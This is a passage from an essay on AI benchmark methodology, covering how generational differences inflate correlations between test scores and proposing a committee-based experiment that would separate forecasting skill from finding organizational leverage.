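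Part of the reason is that AI models come in generations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, which inflates the correlations between tests. In an invented example, two old and two new models take a forecasting test and a mapping test:

| Model | Forecasting | Mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 40 | 22 |
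| Old model B | 42 | 20 |
| New model C | 60 | 52 |
| New model D | 62 | 50 |

Forecasting and mapping scores have a correlation of 0.99 across all four models, but within each generation, the model that forecasts better is worse at mapping. A developer who used forecasting scores to judge whether C or D maps organizations better would pick the wrong one.

Comparing models with similar release dates only partly controls for general capability. Models released at the same time still differ in capability, for example because some are larger. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the leading factor still accounted for about 60% of the variation the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%.

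There are some signs of more specialised skills. Krakauer found that the leading factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among later ones, but the later group contained only four models. Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on a work-related benchmark slightly better than one factor did with the statistical methods that predicted best, but one factor did better with others. Among current models, a particular forecasting score might therefore indicate something about mapping that a general index doesn't, but the benchmarks that Zhu and Krakauer analysed can't show how much.

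The closest direct comparison is the larger Freeciv study by Li, Yu and colleagues. The model that was best at numerical forecasts in that study did much worse at judging the direction of an edit's effects, but one model's ranks aren't enough to show how closely the two skills are related.

### A test that would decide the matter

The following design is a proposal made here, not one taken from the studies above. An evaluator would put all four questions from the council example to the same models about the same institutions:

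| Question | What the model submits | What the evaluator compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | A probability for each decision | The outcome |
| Who decides, and who relies on whom? | A map of advice links and vetoes | A survey of members and staff from the same week |
| What would happen if something changed? | The effect of each action on a fixed list | The effect in a randomized trial |
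| Where is the leverage? | One action from the list, given the costs | The action with the largest measured effect per unit of cost |

Committees that award many small grants would be suitable if they agreed to take part. For each application, a lottery could decide whether staff brief the chair in person, send every member a one-page summary or do nothing extra. These actions are harmless, and their effects would show whether the chair's opinion matters more than the other members'. The evaluator would give every model the same documents, saved before the decisions, and leave out any record of how members planned to vote.

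Real committees would supply only a few such measurements. With 100 applications in each group and about half of them successful, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The evaluator would therefore also need simulated committees, in which she could change one member's position and rerun the same meeting hundreds of times. She would then use the real committees to check whether skill in the simulation carries over to people.

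To hold general capability constant, an evaluator could calculate the partial correlation between forecasting and leverage scores. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 30 models if the true partial correlation is 0.5 and about 86 if it is 0.3. Several versions of one model wouldn't count as separate models, because they share most of their strengths and weaknesses. Few developers could assemble 86 models that are different enough.

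Comparing each model with itself across committees would need fewer models and would hold general capability constant. The evaluator would check whether a model that forecasts one committee's decisions better than most committees' also finds leverage there better than usual. Some committees are easier for every model, perhaps because they publish detailed minutes, so the evaluator would first subtract the average score of all models on each committee. If forecasting and finding leverage draw on the same knowledge, a model that still scores well on a committee at one task should tend to score well there at the other.

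An experiment on the models would be more conclusive. The evaluator would add the true map to the documents for a random half of the committees. If accurate forecasts depend on knowing who decides, the map should improve them. For another random selection of committees, she would add the vote tracker she had left out. If the tracker greatly improves the forecasts but not the choice of action, a model can raise its forecasting score without getting better at finding leverage.
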